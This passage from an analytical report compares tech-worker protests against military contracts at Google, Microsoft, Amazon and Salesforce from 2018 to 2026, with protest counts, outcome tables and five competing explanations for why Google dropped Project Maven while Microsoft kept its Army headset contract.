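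Tan, who was organizing at Microsoft at the time, found few internal channels for political discussion in such a large and divided company. On the coalition's Slack, he met colleagues who shared his frustrations and brought them into an existing organizing committee. This is first-hand evidence that the coalition gave organizers at Microsoft practical help, but Tan and Redwine do not connect the committee to the headset letter. When the letter came out in February 2019, the coalition publicized it in its newsletter, *Issue 37* (2019), but did not claim to have organized it.

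There is no record of the coalition giving comparable help with the Amazon and Salesforce letters. Tan and Redwine write that many of the people behind the early campaigns at Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft were members, which is plausible, but their membership does not show that the coalition planned any of the campaigns. In July 2018 its newsletter, *Issue 10* (2018), expressed solidarity by praising protesters at Microsoft's offices and reporting that vendors were refusing to attend Salesforce's annual conference. KQED's *In a Direct Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize* describes #TechWontBuildIt meetings that the coalition held that month in Seattle and San Francisco, where more than 100 workers discussed how to challenge their employers. Some attendees may have used what they learned, but no one has linked the meetings to a particular letter.

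The coalition is still active, though it publishes much less. Its blog carried a newsletter almost every week in early 2019 but fewer than a dozen posts in 2025 and 2026. Blog posts are a poor measure of its activity, however, because it does most of its work on Slack and in local meetings. Levi's *Corporate Targets for Tech Worker Activism Against ICE*, written for the coalition in February 2026, describes new campaigns against ICE contracts, including a letter that over a thousand Google workers signed. The coalition and Collective Action in Tech, a project that archives such protests, announced a national conference in New York for October 2026.

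### Counting the protests

Boag and colleagues used the Collective Action in Tech archive, which Tan began. Its compilers searched news databases for articles in which words such as "employee" appeared close to words such as "petition" or "strike". The researchers took the 139 entries tagged "ethics" up to 2021 and split those that described more than one action, which gave 150 actions. They sorted these using the political scientist Gene Sharp's catalogue of 198 nonviolent methods. Letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150, while only 13 were assemblies and 11 were protest strikes. The letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce were therefore typical in form, and the combination of a petition, resignations and a refusal to build at Google was unusual.

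*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) covered two companies, Google and Microsoft, over a longer period and counted individual acts as well as collective ones. A search of US newspapers up to March 2025 returned 11,859 articles, and the 154 relevant ones described 153 actions. The actions peaked in the late 2010s, and more took place at Google than at Microsoft. They included 33 anonymous leaks, 33 quiet internal protests such as petitions, and 25 lawsuits. Letters and petitions made up a smaller share of actions than in the other study, largely because Abdalla included disputes over pay, discrimination and harassment, which employees often take to court.

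Both counts depend on what journalists noticed and chose to print, so they can miss protests that stay inside a company. According to Kim's account of Maven, Google employees were objecting by September 2017 and took their concerns to human resources, the ethics compliance team and Greene months before any newspaper knew of the contract. If management had given way then, neither study would have recorded the protest. Press-based counts also favour famous companies and office staff, and they give a letter with 50 signatures the same weight as the Google walkout of November 2018, which more than 20,000 people joined. Abdalla notes that the decline after the peak could reflect harsher treatment of protesters or a loss of interest among editors.

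Employers had adapted. Abdalla describes more retaliation against activists, along with contract clauses that prevent a company from cancelling because of worker pressure. Such a clause would have blocked the immediate cancellation of Maven that the petitioners demanded, but not Google's decision not to renew the contract. Google also hired IRI Consultants, a firm known for opposing unions, in 2019. Abdalla thinks these changes partly explain why protests now succeed less often, but this explanation can't be tested with the newspaper count, which records actions and not their results.

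### What each campaign won

Only the Google campaign ended a contract. Amazon's result is the hardest to classify because the company eventually granted part of one demand, but for reasons largely unrelated to the letter.

| Campaign | Highest reported number of signers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven | Nearly 5,000 | An ended contract, through non-renewal, and a published policy that Google weakened in 2025 |
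| Microsoft, Army headset | 250 | Nothing |
| Amazon, Rekognition and Palantir | 500 | A changed policy on police use two years later, mainly owing to outside pressure; nothing on Palantir |
| Salesforce, border agency | More than 650 | A new ethics office; the company kept the contract |

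## Why Google let its contract lapse and Microsoft kept its own

Neither company has released its deliberations, so any explanation has to rest on the circumstances. Five factors may explain the different outcomes: how hard employees pushed, what the company stood to lose by giving in, what it had already said in public, how much military business it had, and when the protest came. Two later disputes, at Microsoft in 2025 and at Google in 2026, offer a rough check on these explanations.

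### Pressure from employees

The outcome is consistent with employee pressure having been decisive, since Google faced more of it and gave more ground. About 5% of Google's staff signed against Maven, while about 0.2% of Microsoft's signed against the headset. Google was also the only one of the two where people resigned or refused to build something.

The resignations may have mattered more than the signatures. When software engineers stop work, the service keeps running and the harm to the company builds slowly. Boag and colleagues therefore argue that engineers' power lies in recruitment, and that companies' fear of losing talent helped some early open letters succeed. On that view, a signature matters mostly because it suggests the signer might leave. Microsoft Workers 4 Good, unlike Google's petitioners, could not point to colleagues who had left.

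About a dozen of Google's roughly 80,000 employees resigned, a loss the company could easily absorb. Microsoft's firmness may also partly explain why so few of its employees signed the February 2019 letter. Brad Smith had told them in October 2018 that the company would keep supplying the military, and anyone who believed him had little reason to sign.

### The cost of giving in

Boag and colleagues quote a rule from Jane McAlevey, an American union organizer and scholar: "High concession costs require high power". Under this rule, the more an employer would lose by granting a demand, the more power employees need to win it. In her examples, a vocal minority of janitors could win because their employer would lose little by agreeing, while hospital nurses who want more staff per patient may have to strike.

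After Donald Trump's 2016 campaign raised the idea of a registry of Muslims, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build one, and companies including Google and Microsoft made similar promises. This concession, which came before Maven, was an easy one for the companies because no one had offered them a contract to build the registry.

Google had far less money at stake in Maven than Microsoft had in its headset contract with the Army. Diane Greene put Maven's value at $9 million, and Google's sales team expected the company's share to be $15 million. The headset contract was worth $479 million, or 32 to 53 times as much. It ran for two years and Maven for 18 months, so it was worth 24 to 40 times as much per year. Google could also let its contract expire and give up only future business, whereas Microsoft was three months into its contract when the workers' letter appeared and would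 have had to break it to withdraw.

The financial gap between the two contracts is smaller if Google's executives were thinking about growth. Google's sales team had noted a programme budget of $250 million a year, about what the Army was paying Microsoft annually, although Google could not have expected to receive all of it. Microsoft's headset business could also grow, and a far larger production contract followed in 2021.

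That later contract also shows the limits of the argument about waiting. Microsoft could have delivered its prototypes and stopped there, as Google did by not renewing, but it signed. It also could have afforded to lose the original contract. Its revenue was about $126 billion for the year to June 2019, and the Army's money came to roughly 0.2% of its annual sales. McAlevey's rule fits the direction of both outcomes, but it can't be used to work out how much pressure would have been enough at Microsoft.

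### Earlier public positions

Four months before the headset letter, Microsoft's president had publicly defended military work with an argument about democracy and national defence. Cancelling the contract would have meant abandoning that argument. Google had no comparable position to protect. Most of its staff had learned of Maven late, and Greene had given them a wrong figure for its value, so management was asking them to trust it on a subject it had been secretive about.

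This explains the anger at Google better than the decision. Google had also taken a public position, that Maven was "non-offensive", and it let the contract lapse anyway. It later deleted its published ban on weapons work when the ban became inconvenient. Public commitments seem to make a reversal harder without ruling one out. Microsoft's position may also have come from its business, since a company with four decades of Pentagon sales has good reason to defend them.

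### Standing at the Pentagon

Over those four decades, Microsoft had gained customers it could lose and the security approvals it needed to win more. Google was a newcomer with a lower security approval, and analysts thought it unlikely to win JEDI. It could give up Maven without endangering an established business.

Google's later conduct supports this explanation. After the Pentagon scrapped JEDI, it planned to divide a similar programme, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, among several suppliers. *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021) reported that Google wanted to take part and that its chances were better than they had been for JEDI. In December 2022, Google won a share of the $9 billion contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

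But a weak position can also be a reason to keep a contract. Google's sales team had called the security certification that came with Maven "priceless" because the company was behind its competitors. Google also stayed in the JEDI contest for four months after it gave up Maven, so its executives had apparently not ruled out Pentagon work in June 2018.

### Timing

Google faced a kind of protest that few technology companies had dealt with. Boag and colleagues find that in 2017 and 2018 a vocal 1% to 3% of a workforce could sometimes win by creating bad publicity, and that companies then learned to wait it out. They draw on the political scientist Leah Stokes, who found that powerful organizations often misjudge a new policy at first and counter it more effectively later.

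By February 2019 Microsoft had eight months of Google's experience to study, including the reaction in Washington. In November 2018 General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking US military officer, publicly criticised technology companies that pursued business in China but would not work with the Pentagon. Microsoft's executives could see that conceding to employees might offend a customer, though there is no direct evidence that they reasoned this way.

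A large protest could still win a demand that would not lose the company customers. In the same month that Microsoft refused to cancel the headset contract, Google ended forced arbitration, the rule that made employees settle disputes privately instead of in court. This followed the November 2018 walkout, in which more than a quarter of Google's workforce took part, according to Boag and colleagues.

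### Did a vocal minority set Google's policy?

Some officials thought Google should never have given in. Michael Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told a security conference in November 2021 that Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed". He thought a well-organized group, smaller than the company's population of veterans and their families, had begun to "dictate an agenda of activism" that management did not fully support. He said the Pentagon would defend Google more forcefully next time.

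Carpenter checked the numbers and found that the 4,000 signers made up about 4% of the workforce, and veterans and serving members of the military about 5%. Brown was therefore roughly right about the sizes of the two groups, although the military figure is from 2021 and the petition from 2018. These figures are weak evidence of employees' opinions, because some veterans may have opposed Maven and no one knows what most employees thought.

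There is better evidence about the wider profession. In a survey of machine-learning researchers reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), 59% supported Google's decision not to renew, 38% of them strongly, and 9% opposed it. The survey ran in September and October 2019 and covered people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading research conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 answered at least part of it, and they were more likely to work in universities than those who did not answer.

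The survey polled researchers rather than Google's staff, and it probably underrepresents engineers who build products and don't publish. Still, it suggests that the petitioners' view was common among the people Google most wanted to hire. In it, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization worked on lethal autonomous weapons. Saying so is easy, and far fewer people actually left over Maven, but an executive in 2018 could not know how many more would follow. Microsoft recruited from the same profession, though, so the survey can't explain why only Google gave way.

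### Google in 2026

Google's return to military work was gradual. After the cloud contract, the Pentagon chose Google in July 2025 as one of four companies to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December the Pentagon launched a staff platform that ran on Gemini, Google's AI model. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents for unclassified work to a workforce of three million and had begun talks about classified work.

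In late April more than 580 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google cannot see what happens on an isolated classified network, so it could not detect a use it had meant to exclude, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The Group of Nine had declined to build this kind of isolation, called an air gap, in 2018. A third of the signers asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

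Google signed the agreement anyway. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google called it an amendment to an existing contract. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters on request. It includes a statement that neither side intends the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording creates no enforceable obligation. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

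The letter reached about 1,000 names within days. That was about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 people Google's parent company employed by then, a tenth of the share that signed in 2018. The share was smaller partly because organizing had become harder. Laura Nolan, the engineer who left over Maven, told Fortune that Google had shut down many mailing lists and the internal social network, where the Maven argument had first spread. She also said layoffs had weakened employees' position. One researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many colleagues didn't know about the agreement.

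Refusing also carried a much greater business risk than it had in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google would have stood apart from its main competitors. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic, the one AI developer that refused, a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In 2018 Google had risked one small contract and its hopes of winning others, but a refusal in 2026 might have lost it customers well beyond the Pentagon.

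The earlier protest had added to that cost. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and feared it might pull out again. Alex Turner, a research scientist, quotes that report in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), his account of trying to stop the agreement from inside the company. He judged that a mass protest would fail and that Google would listen only to a few people it could not replace, so he gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to one of them, chief scientist Jeff Dean. Dean signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic, but the agreement went ahead. Turner's account is partisan and relies in places on private conversations that no one else can check.

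Google still declined some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg News, which Turner also quotes, found that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. An ethics panel can reject a drone project because its purpose is clear, but under an agreement that allows any lawful purpose, Google may never learn of the particular uses a panel would want to examine.

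Resignations followed through the year:

- Turner left after the agreement and published his account in July.
- René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, quit in June with a letter, quoted by Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, which argued that the government had repeatedly treated violations of international law as lawful.
- Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, left in October over what he considered inadequate oversight, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).
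- Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, stopped work the day after the agreement became public, as Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, recounts. She formally resigned on 20 October.

None of this changed the agreement. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise, and Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. The known concession, a small one, came in November. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that after Liguori publicly criticised Google despite a lifetime ban in her contract, an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against former employees. Google lost no revenue from this concession, as one would expect from McAlevey's rule.

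### Microsoft in 2025

Microsoft did make a partial concession in a later dispute. Employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid had protested since 2024 against the company's contracts with Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with an Israeli-Palestinian publication and a Hebrew-language outlet, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

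On 25 September Brad Smith told employees in a published statement that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that an internal review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. This was a specific military use that the company would refuse, which Smith had not named in 2018. Microsoft kept its other Israeli business, including cybersecurity work.

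Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, not the protests. Microsoft had fired two employees in October 2024 after they organized a vigil at its headquarters, more in the spring of 2025 after interruptions at company events, and four that August after demonstrations on its campus, including a sit-in at Smith's office. The protesters had kept the contracts in the news for a year, but Microsoft acted only when journalists produced evidence that a customer was breaking its rules. Google has also faced an accusation of retaliation. *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested* (Booth, 2026) reports that an engineer who handed out flyers at DeepMind's London offices brought a claim for unfair dismissal in May 2026.

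The Israeli case is evidence that timing alone does not explain the different outcomes, because Microsoft made this concession years after companies had supposedly learned to wait protests out. It also weakens the explanation based on public positions, because Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, then cut off part of a customer's service four months later. But Microsoft could present the decision as enforcing an existing rule, and it withdrew only some services from one unit, a much smaller concession than cancelling the Army headset would have been.

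The four cases are too few to show which of the five explanations is right. All five predict the outcomes of the three disputes over Pentagon work, so those disputes give no reason to prefer one. Only the Israeli dispute distinguishes between them. It best fits the concession-cost argument, but it also differs from the others in having a foreign customer and a complaint about surveillance rather than weapons.

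| | Google, 2018 | Microsoft, 2019 | Google, 2026 | Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Thousands of names, refusals, resignations | At most 250 names | About 1,000 names, several resignations | Sit-ins and disruptions, plus press evidence |
| Concession cost | Low | High | High, with a risk of penalties | Low |
| Earlier position | Little public defence of military work | Public defence of military work | Weapons ban already deleted | Existing rule against mass surveillance |
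| Business position | Newcomer | Established supplier | Established supplier | Established supplier |
| Timing | Early | After Google's retreat | Late | Late |
| Outcome | Non-renewal | Contract kept | Agreement signed | Some services cut |
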